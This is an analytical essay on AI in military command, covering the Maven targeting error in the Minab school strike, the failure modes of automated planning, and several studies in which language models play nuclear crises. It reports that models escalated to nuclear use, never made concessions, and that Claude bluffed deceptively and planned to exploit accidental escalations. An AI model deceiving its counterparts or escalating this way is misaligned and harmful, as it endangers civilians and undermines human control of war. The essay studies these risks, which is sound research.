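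AI's role is much less clear. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. That month, officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. By September, officials involved in the internal investigation partly blamed the technology, telling Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag outdated information. Maven had the school under its old classification and recommended it as a target for the first day. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

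These accounts are compatible. The record was wrong before it reached Maven, and nothing in Maven caught the error. Nobody has disclosed whether a machine-learning component moved the school up the list, or whether officers working by hand from the same database would have chosen it too. The officials spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon's own report was nearly complete but unpublished for months. Hegseth's advisers meant to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It was still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

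The software most plausibly made a difference by saving time. In past wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. The Los Angeles Times reports that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. But Hegseth had also dismantled most of the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

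The best-supported death toll is 156 or 157. Amnesty International and the local prosecutor both arrived at 156, including 120 children, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Earlier figures varied more and were probably too high. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, or 182 people, while Air Force Times gave 168 as the total, so someone may have confused the number of children with the overall toll.

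A military can also bomb the wrong target without AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had put a Yugoslav arms agency in the wrong place on the map, and the databases of protected sites still gave the embassy's old address.

### Numbers that stand in for victory

No one can measure how close an enemy is to giving up, so commanders count something that usually accompanies it. Once promotions depend on the count, officers gain by raising it whether or not that helps win the war. Economists call this Goodhart's law. The problem can be worse with software, because a search program tries thousands of plans and keeps those with the highest scores, including any that score well only because the measure is faulty.

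The American command in Vietnam relied heavily on the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported. The theory was that the communists would stop fighting once they lost men faster than they could replace them. The 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemies in the Mekong Delta during Operation Speedy Express, between December 1968 and May 1969, but captured only 748 weapons. The Army's inspector general later estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed American generals who had served in Vietnam, only 2 per cent thought the body count was a valid measure of progress.

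The Hamlet Evaluation System came closer to automation. From 1967, American advisers graded roughly 12,000 hamlets every month on 18 indicators, and a computer turned the grades into maps and percentages. At the end of that year, the system classified about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people as living in relatively secure areas. Weeks later, the communists attacked most of the provincial capitals in the Tet offensive. The grades may still have been accurate, since they described hamlets and much of the offensive hit towns. But the percentage would have misled anyone who used it to judge how the war was going.

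A month into the war with Iran, American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets, according to O'Connor. In July, Admiral Cooper reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He was judging in hindsight, and nobody knows what a smaller campaign would have achieved. Still, the number of targets struck measures how much force the two countries used, and it would have been better to achieve the same result with 3,000 strikes.

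### Unfamiliar conditions

A program that learns from examples can fail when new data differs from those examples, often without reporting lower confidence. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles in images. It had learned from the data of one sensor, which viewed a single missile at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked down almost vertically on several missiles. The program was right only about 25 per cent of the time, although it reported 90 per cent confidence. A planner that relied on that figure could divert the corps at the river to avoid missile launchers that did not exist.

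Generals also apply old lessons to new wars. In 1940 French commanders expected the main German attack through Belgium and placed their weaker divisions opposite the Ardennes, where the German tanks came through. An officer may notice that events no longer make sense and ask why, but the French high command was slow to do so. Developers can also build a program to warn when its inputs look unlike its training data. These warnings help most when the difference is obvious and may miss subtle changes.

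### Deception

Sensors detect signs of a target, such as engine noise, and an enemy who knows the signs can fake them cheaply. In Operation Igloo White, which ran from the late 1960s until 1973, American aircraft dropped thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. The sensors picked up sound and vibration, and some detected people by smell. Computers at a base in Thailand used the signals to predict where truck convoys would be, and controllers sent aircraft to bomb them. The operation cost about a billion dollars a year.

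By several accounts, North Vietnamese troops played recordings of trucks and hung up bags of urine as decoys, and the aircraft bombed empty jungle. No reliable figure exists for how often this worked. The claimed results were certainly too high. Senate investigators found in 1971 that the Air Force's count of trucks destroyed the previous year far exceeded the number the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. Double counting could explain the excess just as well as decoys could. In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery, so a great deal of equipment had evidently got through.

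Deception worked just as well on human generals in 1944. Dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents persuaded German commanders that the main landing would come near Calais, and they kept strong forces there for weeks after the Allies had landed in Normandy. Software adds a new danger. The Allies could not test their tricks on the German commanders in advance, but an enemy who obtains a copy of a planning program can try thousands of tricks on it in private and use only the one that works.

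### The same error everywhere

In February 2007, a group of American F-22 fighters flew from Hawaii towards Japan. When they crossed the International Date Line, a software fault disabled their navigation and other systems, and they had to follow their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Every aircraft ran the same code, so better pilots could not have prevented the failure. Engineers had a fix for the whole fleet within about two days. Shared software spreads corrections as fast as errors, but only after someone has found the error.

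Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on command. Suppose 20 generals each face the same kind of situation, and each has a 5 per cent chance of making a serious mistake. On average, one of them will make one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that five or more of them do is about 0.3 per cent. If one program with the same 5 per cent chance of misjudging that kind of situation replaces all 20, the average is still one mistake, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 20 forces make the same mistake at once.

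An army can usually survive the defeat of one corps, because the others can cover the gap, but it may not survive the defeat of 20. When every headquarters uses the same system, they could all make the same error at once, so the average number of errors is a poor measure of the risk. An army could reasonably prefer several different programs, even if each were slightly worse than the best one.

Generals vary more than copies of a program do, but their errors aren't independent either. Officers attend the same staff colleges and read the same doctrine, and in 1914 the French, German and Austrian armies all attacked at heavy cost because they believed the offensive would bring a quick victory.

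### When speed is worth the errors

Armies want machines in command mainly because they are fast, and slowness can also kill. A simple rule weighs the two. Suppose the staff takes h hours longer than the machine to decide, each hour of delay costs c, and one wrong decision costs L. The machine errs with probability m and the staff with probability s. The staff's decision then has an expected cost of c × h + L × s, and the machine's has an expected cost of L × m. Delegating is cheaper when

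c × h > L × (m − s).

In an invented example, a machine decides six hours faster than the staff while enemy guns kill two soldiers an hour, so its speed saves 12 lives. The machine's error rate is 5 percentage points higher than the staff's. If each error kills 200 people, the extra errors kill 10 people on average, and delegation still saves lives overall. If each error kills more than 240 people, delegation loses more lives than it saves.

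When the machine errs less often than the staff, the right-hand side is negative, so the rule favours the machine even if it saves no time. Anyone who accepts the rule but still wants a human to decide therefore needs a reason other than results, such as the objections about respect and arbitrary power.

The variables are hard to estimate honestly. The value of c should reflect the harm from delaying the particular decision, not the whole attack. In the Minab strike, an advocate of speed could point out that the planners wanted to cripple Iran's forces before they could respond, so delay would have hurt the attack as a whole. But buildings can't move, and leaving one doubtful site off the first day's list would have done very little harm. In a crisis, c may even be negative, if waiting gives the other side time to back down.

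The rule also depends on the machine and the staff making the same number of decisions. Suppose a staff chooses 100 targets a day and gets 3 per cent of them wrong, while software chooses 1,000 and gets 1 per cent wrong. The staff makes three mistakes a day and the software makes ten. Each of the software's choices is more reliable, but more people die by mistake. Whether that is wasteful depends on whether the extra 900 strikes bring the end of the war any closer.

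An army could use some of the time a machine saves to check its plan. Suppose the staff errs in 5% of decisions and the machine in 10%, and each error kills 400 people. Including deaths from delay, expected deaths are 32 for the staff's decision and 40 for the machine's. If officers spend an hour checking the machine's plan and catch half its errors, expected deaths fall to 22. This result depends on officers catching half the errors, and people often miss errors in a machine's output.

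### The record of human generals

The rule compares the machine with the generals an army actually has, and some generals have been terrible. On 1 July 1916, British troops attacked on the Somme after a week of shelling that their commanders expected to destroy the German defences. The shelling failed to do so along much of the front, and about 19,000 British soldiers died that day. Douglas Haig, the British commander, continued the offensive until November. Historians still dispute how much of this was waste, because the battle also drew German troops away from the French at Verdun.

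People can also make mistakes when their equipment works correctly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

A death on one's own side can be just as hard to classify. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army's review found that "[e]very effort was made" to prevent loss of life, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. In sworn statements attached to the review, soldiers said they had asked for a system to stop drones and that the Army had called it "not a priority" for the site, according to WSOC-TV's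 *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*. One soldier said the Army had denied overhead cover because another location needed the resources more. If that location was in greater danger, the refusal may have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly, and whoever calculates the human error rate has to decide whether to count it as an error.

Strategic decisions are too rare for anyone to measure whether machines or generals make fewer errors. Telling an error rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 430 comparable decisions from the machine and as many from the generals. A country may make a decision like the invasion of Normandy once in a century. Even 20 strategic decisions without a single error would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 14 per cent. The stakes are also so high that tiny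 differences in error rate matter. If a wrong decision would kill 100,000 people and the machine's speed saves 12 lives, delegation saves lives overall only if the machine's error rate is less than about one in 8,000 above the general's, a difference too small for any exercise to measure.

So the rule can't justify handing strategic decisions to a machine to save time. It also can't show that generals make those decisions better, because nobody has measured how often generals get them wrong.

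### Evidence that a machine wastes less

Armies could collect good evidence on tactical decisions because these are frequent. The staff and the machine would each write a plan from the same information and seal it together with a forecast of the losses on each side, the civilian deaths and the time needed. The army would carry out one of the plans, and independent assessors would compare that plan's forecast with what happened. Speed and the number of targets found would not count as good evidence, since a wasteful system can excel at both.

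Nobody would see the results of the rejected plan. But when officers judged the two plans equally good, the army could choose one at random. After several hundred such cases, it could compare the losses under each kind of plan, without having knowingly sent anyone out on the worse one.

This test depends on someone counting the results honestly, which armies often fail to do. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies current practice could speed up such errors. His view fits Minab, where the old record went uncorrected for years before the strike.

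Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many it missed. The Pentagon could find out by planting a few hundred outdated records in a test database and counting how many the software flags, and how many correct records it flags by mistake. If it raised too many false alarms, officers would probably start to ignore its alerts, as commanders reportedly ignored the warnings before the strike.

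The tests would also need an opponent who is trying to win. The opposing team could have a copy of the software for a month beforehand, to look for tricks like the recorded truck noise in Laos. The army would have to repeat at least some of the tests after every major update, because a new version may fail where the old one succeeded.

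## How AI systems behave against an opponent in a crisis

In October 1950, Douglas MacArthur told Truman that China was very unlikely to enter the Korean War. American troops were advancing towards the Chinese border. China had warned, through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, that it would fight if American troops crossed into North Korea, but officials in Washington thought it was bluffing. By early December, the Chinese army had driven MacArthur's forces into a long retreat. His advance was a reasonable way to finish off the North Koreans, but it failed because he misjudged how China would react.

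States rely on generals to judge how an opponent will react. This is the third condition for trusting a general, and it takes a different skill from finding the best plan. When the corps picks a river crossing, its choice doesn't change the river's depth, so the planner can look for the action a with the highest value, U(a). Against an opponent, the value is U(a, b), where b is the opponent's action, and the opponent chooses b partly by guessing a. Each side's best move therefore depends on what the other side expects.

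Military moves also serve as signals to a rival. A government that flies bombers to a forward base may frighten its rival into backing down, or convince it that an attack is coming and it should strike first. A simulation can show which will happen only if the simulated rival reasons like the real one. If the rival also relies on software, the planner has to predict what a program will do when nobody on the planner's side has seen it.

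Chess programs play very well against an opponent who reacts, but a nuclear crisis differs from chess in two ways. Both sides can lose everything, and neither knows how much risk the other will accept. In chess, one player's loss is the other's gain, and both players can see the whole board.

### Payne's crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

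The two invented countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has 1,944 nuclear warheads and a small army. The other has 347 warheads, 140 army divisions and a leader whom the briefing describes as unpredictable. Depending on the scenario, they quarrel over an ally's confidence, a mineral deposit, a disputed territory or the survival of a government. Some scenarios have a deadline between turns 12 and 20, and the rest can run for up to 40 turns.

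On each turn, a model assessed itself and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal could differ from the action, so a model could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne assigned each option a number, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions.

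He also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, the lowest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental.

### Threats, deadlines and accidents

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games. Claude reached the level of nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The figures for the three models may overstate how often they fired a weapon, because Payne counted every choice at 450 or above, including two threats (at 850 and 950) in which a country aims at cities but does not fire.

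Sources use the 95 per cent figure for different things. Payne gives it for mutual signalling and later for games with tactical nuclear use. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a statement from his university, King's College London, applies it to threats of nuclear strikes. Live Science gives the most alarming version in its headline, *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, and the article also notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed.

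No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option the models chose was to send all forces back to where they had started, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their moves.

Deadlines changed who won. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
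|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and lost. Its escalation peaked at a median of 175, the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median peak rose to 900, and GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in all eight games. On the last turn of the contest for minerals, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". In another game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12 and predicted at most a nuclear test as a warning, but GPT-5.2 threatened its cities and won.

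Mistaken forecasts of this kind ruined MacArthur's advance. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponent's next move by at least 200 points in 11 per cent of its forecasts, Gemini in 8 per cent and Claude in 6 per cent. For comparison, 150 points separate all-out conventional war from a nuclear test meant as a warning.

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, and in his main text Payne attributes both cases to the game's accident rule, which escalated a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Some of his footnotes read as if GPT-5.2 had chosen all-out war itself. The main text fits the rules better, because the warning is one step below all-out war and the strikes are three steps below, both within the range of an accident.

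Accidental escalations happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, although the option was in their prompts, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Claude sometimes planned to exploit its own accidents. Threats worked poorly, with opponents de-escalating on the turn after a nuclear-level move only 25 per cent of the time.

Claude's signals were a poor guide to its actions once the stakes rose. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels, where nuclear weapons come in, its actions went beyond its signals 70 per cent of the time. Payne interprets this as calculated deception. Claude's written reasoning often supports that interpretation, though a model's written rationale is weak evidence of what produced its choice.

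### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game. A country could win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, because mutual destruction occurred only if both sides launched one on the same turn. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. The models were not given the formula, but they received the territorial balance each turn and could have worked out the pattern.

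This makes the lack of concessions less surprising. In a real crisis, a government can offer a concession in exchange for something else, but under this game's rules a concession gave up territory and gained nothing in return. This also helps explain why GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games. It played as if avoiding nuclear war mattered more than territory. Most people would want that from a commander, but it didn't count toward the score.

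Some of the briefings also strongly encouraged attack. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the side that struck first would probably survive, according to the prompt, and success required "decisive nuclear action". A human general given that briefing by superiors he trusted might have launched too. But in the same scenario, Claude objected that the intelligence behind the warning had significant gaps. It began by sending its forces back to their starting positions, and later won.

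Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story that came with it. The scenarios with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the higher stakes as much as to the deadline. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate the percentages precisely.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran another game with AI players, set in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. Payne's results had led League and Dawson to expect worse, so they raised the stakes and gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. As their title suggests, they don't think anyone yet knows what makes AI players escalate.

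### One question at a time

A model's choices in a game depend on its opponent's moves, the score and luck, as well as its own tendencies. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these other influences by asking single multiple-choice questions. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and Scale AI, which makes Donovan. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

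In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Recommendations of nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never made one.

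That is much more reassuring than Payne's tournament, though a crisis involves many decisions. If a system had a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each of 15 turns, and the turns were independent, its chance of doing so at least once would be 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 per cent. Real turns are not independent, since a country that has just been attacked faces a different choice from one that hasn't. The calculation only shows that a low rate per question can still mean a much higher rate per crisis.

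The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, though only the order of the options had changed. Greater consistency did not necessarily mean greater restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

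How often the models chose nuclear options depended more on the country they advised than on added sentences about the threat it faced. Across all the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

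### The language of the prompt

The language in which a model reasons can affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a board game, after nine scripted rounds. A launch would win the game at once, and the opponent could not retaliate. In the prompt, Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Each of nine models played 30 times for every combination of position (losing, even or winning) and language (English, Japanese, French or Portuguese).

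Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched from the winning position, where it had no need to, in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. From the even position, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese runs. Its launch rate from the losing position was only slightly lower in Japanese than in English. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched from the winning position in 53 per cent of English runs, 13 per cent of Japanese runs and every French and Portuguese run. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language.

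Touchent then kept the winning prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to use for its analysis. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Without this instruction, the ordinary English prompt had produced launches in 40 per cent of runs, so telling the model to write its whole analysis in English more than doubled the rate. Staff officers might add such an instruction simply to get a fuller report.

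One possible explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on the people they harmed. Claude brought up moral considerations more often in Japanese than in English. In the English runs from the winning position, it launched in one of the 13 cases where it used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. This doesn't prove that using moral words made it less likely to launch, because the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

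### One model in three tests

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, and its behaviour differed greatly between them. In Jensen and colleagues' experiment, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. In Payne's games without a deadline, it reached the level of nuclear use in one case out of six, counting both sides of its game against itself. In Touchent's experiment, it launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, whatever the position or language.

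The experiments differed in what they rewarded. Jensen and colleagues offered no reward, Payne rewarded territory, and Touchent guaranteed victory to anyone who launched. The most natural explanation is that the model largely pursued the goal each prompt gave it. If so, an army can't learn how aggressive a model is in general. It can only test the model with the orders, briefings and scoring it would have in service, and small changes to any of them could invalidate the result.

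Critics can also object that the models had clear signs that the crises were invented. Touchent used a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked openly about a nuclear strike. A model that launches in a game might therefore refuse in a war. But an army would probably have the refusals removed before fielding a model, since it would have little use for a planner that refuses. Neither the launches nor the refusals show how that altered model would behave.

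Developers have released newer models since Payne's tests, so his percentages describe systems that few armies would now choose, but his method is still useful because anyone can run the same scenarios on a new model. Payne recommends testing models both with and without deadlines, since GPT-5.2 would have seemed like a cautious adviser if he had run only the open-ended games.

### Restraint on request

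If prompts can make a model aggressive, they may also make it careful. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of a 2024 experiment in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 in charge of eight invented nations. In the 2024 experiment, all the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Those models are now several generations old, but the experiment started this line of research.

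Elbaum and Panter ran a game in which one small model, Mistral-7B, controlled all eight nations for 14 simulated days. The model had little safety training and chose from 27 kinds of action. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack. They ran the game ten times for each change they made.

With the standard prompt, the average score per nation was 6.37. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, cut the score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, to 2.76. It also eliminated nuclear actions, compared with about six across the ten standard games. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference.

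Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their changes were easy to make and worked on a model that should have been hard to restrain. But the scores did not measure whether any nation achieved its aims, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have counted as a success. All eight nations also ran on the same model with the same instruction, so the careful nations faced only other careful nations.

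Payne's open-ended games come closer to the harder case. GPT-5.2 lost every time it held back against an opponent that didn't. Claude learned to discount GPT-5.2's threats because GPT-5.2 repeatedly failed to act on them. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The game between two copies of Claude ended on turn 7, with one side threatening the other's cities. An instruction to be careful may therefore keep the peace between two states that both use it, but leave a state vulnerable if its rival doesn't. Governments faced this problem long before computers, and no known prompt wording solves it.

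### Exchanges too fast to stop

In Payne's game, the models moved in turns. Real systems could react to each other continuously, and a fight could grow before any leader heard of it. Suppose, as a simplified example, that two automated defence systems each answer an attack within ten seconds, using 1.1 times the force of that attack. After n replies, the force is 1.1ⁿ times that of the first shot. It passes ten times the first shot's force after about 24 replies, or four minutes. If a president needed 15 minutes to assemble advisers, the systems would have exchanged about 90 replies by then.

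If one system answers each attack with j times the force it received and the other answers with k times, the exchange grows when j × k is greater than 1 and dies away when it is less. A system that always answers with 0.9 times the force it received will calm a fight with a rival that uses 1.1 times, since the product is 0.99. Against a rival that uses 1.2 times, the product is 1.08 and the fight grows. So an army can't establish that its system is safe by testing it alone, and it is unlikely to have access to its rival's system.

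Financial markets provide the usual example. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*). Prices soon recovered. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far too fast, which they could do because every trader on an exchange has to obey its rules. Two hostile states have no such authority above them, so each would have to build a pause into its own systems and trust the other not to exploit it.

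The danger is smaller where war is slow. An armoured division takes days to cross a country, however quickly its orders arrive, and leaders can countermand those orders on the way. Missile defence, drones and cyber-attacks leave them much less time to intervene. In Johnson's Taiwan scenario, a decision by drones was enough to begin the exchange.

People have also made war plans that left them too little time to think. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the German army against Russia alone, hoping to keep France and Britain out of the war. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him this was impossible because the army had spent years preparing to mobilise against France and could not improvise another plan. The Kaiser still had hours in which to ask for a change.

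### Automated retaliation as a commitment

A state may also automate to convince its rival that nobody can stop the response. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out would invite one's own destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

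Put as a formula, a rival that cares only about expected losses gives way when

c < q × L,

where c is what it loses by giving way, L is what it would lose in a nuclear attack, and q is the probability it assigns to the attack if it stands firm. A human leader can always change his mind, which keeps q low. A machine that launches automatically raises q, provided the rival knows about the machine and believes that it works.

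The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Once someone had switched it on and it had detected an explosion, it checked whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who would have made the final decision.

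The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. A secret system cannot deter an opponent who doesn't know it exists. Some of the people who worked on Perimeter have said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, who would have less reason to fire at the first doubtful warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died. If that is right, automating part of the retaliation process made it easier for leaders to wait before deciding whether to launch.

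Schwartz and Horowitz tested the open kind of threat in a survey of 800 British adults in September 2023. All respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 and a vague warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read that Russia had threatened at least one nuclear strike if NATO did so. Half were told that Putin would make the final decision, and the other half that a computer would launch automatically.

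People who read that a computer would decide put the chance of a nuclear strike 12.3 percentage points higher on average than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also less willing to cross Russia's line. In the computer group, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9 per cent in the Putin group. The first survey's wording stressed that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second survey of about 1,060 people and a third survey of 117 members of Parliament. Across the three surveys they found some support for the effect of automation, though they call it somewhat inconsistent.

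These answers concern an imagined crisis, and a government under real threat might find out more about the machine before giving way. The temptation to automate is still real, and it is strongest for a state that wants to keep something it has seized. But automating also risks a launch by mistake. The imagined Russian system would launch as soon as its sensors reported a missile or a strike aircraft, and sensors give false alarms, as Soviet satellites did in 1983, when Stanislav Petrov decided not to believe them. If both states automate, neither government can back down in a crisis.

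Software can also produce a wrong assessment of an opponent long before anyone launches a weapon. The Soviet program VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mainly information that fitted their fears, and Schwartz and Horowitz link its bias to the Soviet nuclear alert during a NATO exercise in 1983.

American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan used people for a similar purpose, giving some commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. This makes retaliation more likely, but an officer may still hesitate or refuse. That possibility makes the threat weaker than one backed by a machine, but it also lowers the risk of retaliating after a false warning.

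### What human leaders and generals do

Nobody has had a group of generals play Payne's game, so there are no human results to compare with his percentages. Jensen and colleagues also lack human results for their questions, and they list a comparison with experts as future work. The few direct comparisons are older. In 2024, researchers ran a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China with 107 national-security experts and then with language models. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a newer game, in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives faced a version of ChatGPT that played Russia in a dispute over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Because the people and the model had different roles, the game can't show which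 would have escalated more in the same position.

People in wargames sometimes use nuclear weapons. In one series that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, officers, officials and academics played a crisis in which some groups could disable the enemy's nuclear command with a cyber-attack. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of those groups launched a nuclear attack. Those rates are well below the ones in Payne's tournament, but the rules were different, and the human players knew that nobody would die.

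After the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both did things that none of Payne's models did. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. When an American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that it had been a navigational error and that he regretted it. When a Soviet crew shot down another American plane over Cuba, Kennedy held off the retaliation his advisers had planned.

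Kennedy was a political leader, however, and his generals gave different advice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff urged him to bomb and then invade Cuba, not knowing that Soviet troops there had tactical nuclear warheads. An AI commander looks reckless compared with Kennedy, but much less clearly so compared with his military advisers. States have usually dealt with aggressive generals by not letting them decide whether to widen a war, as Truman did with MacArthur.

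The good record of human leaders may also be partly due to luck. Payne points out that nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and that nobody can study a great-power crisis that ended in nuclear war because none has. He suggests that fear helped Kennedy and Khrushchev stop, and that models lack it. Fear can also push leaders to strike before the enemy does, so its absence could make models safer than human leaders in some crises and more dangerous in others.

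A fairer test, though still a game, would give serving officers Payne's briefings, with the same deadlines and hidden accidents, and compare their forecasts and choices with those of current models. Some games should let the players bargain, and the scoring should include deaths. Pitting officers against models would also help, since an AI commander's first opponent may well be human. With 200 games on each side, researchers could reliably detect a difference between, say, nuclear use in 20 per cent of games and in 35 per cent.

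## Whether people can supervise an AI commander

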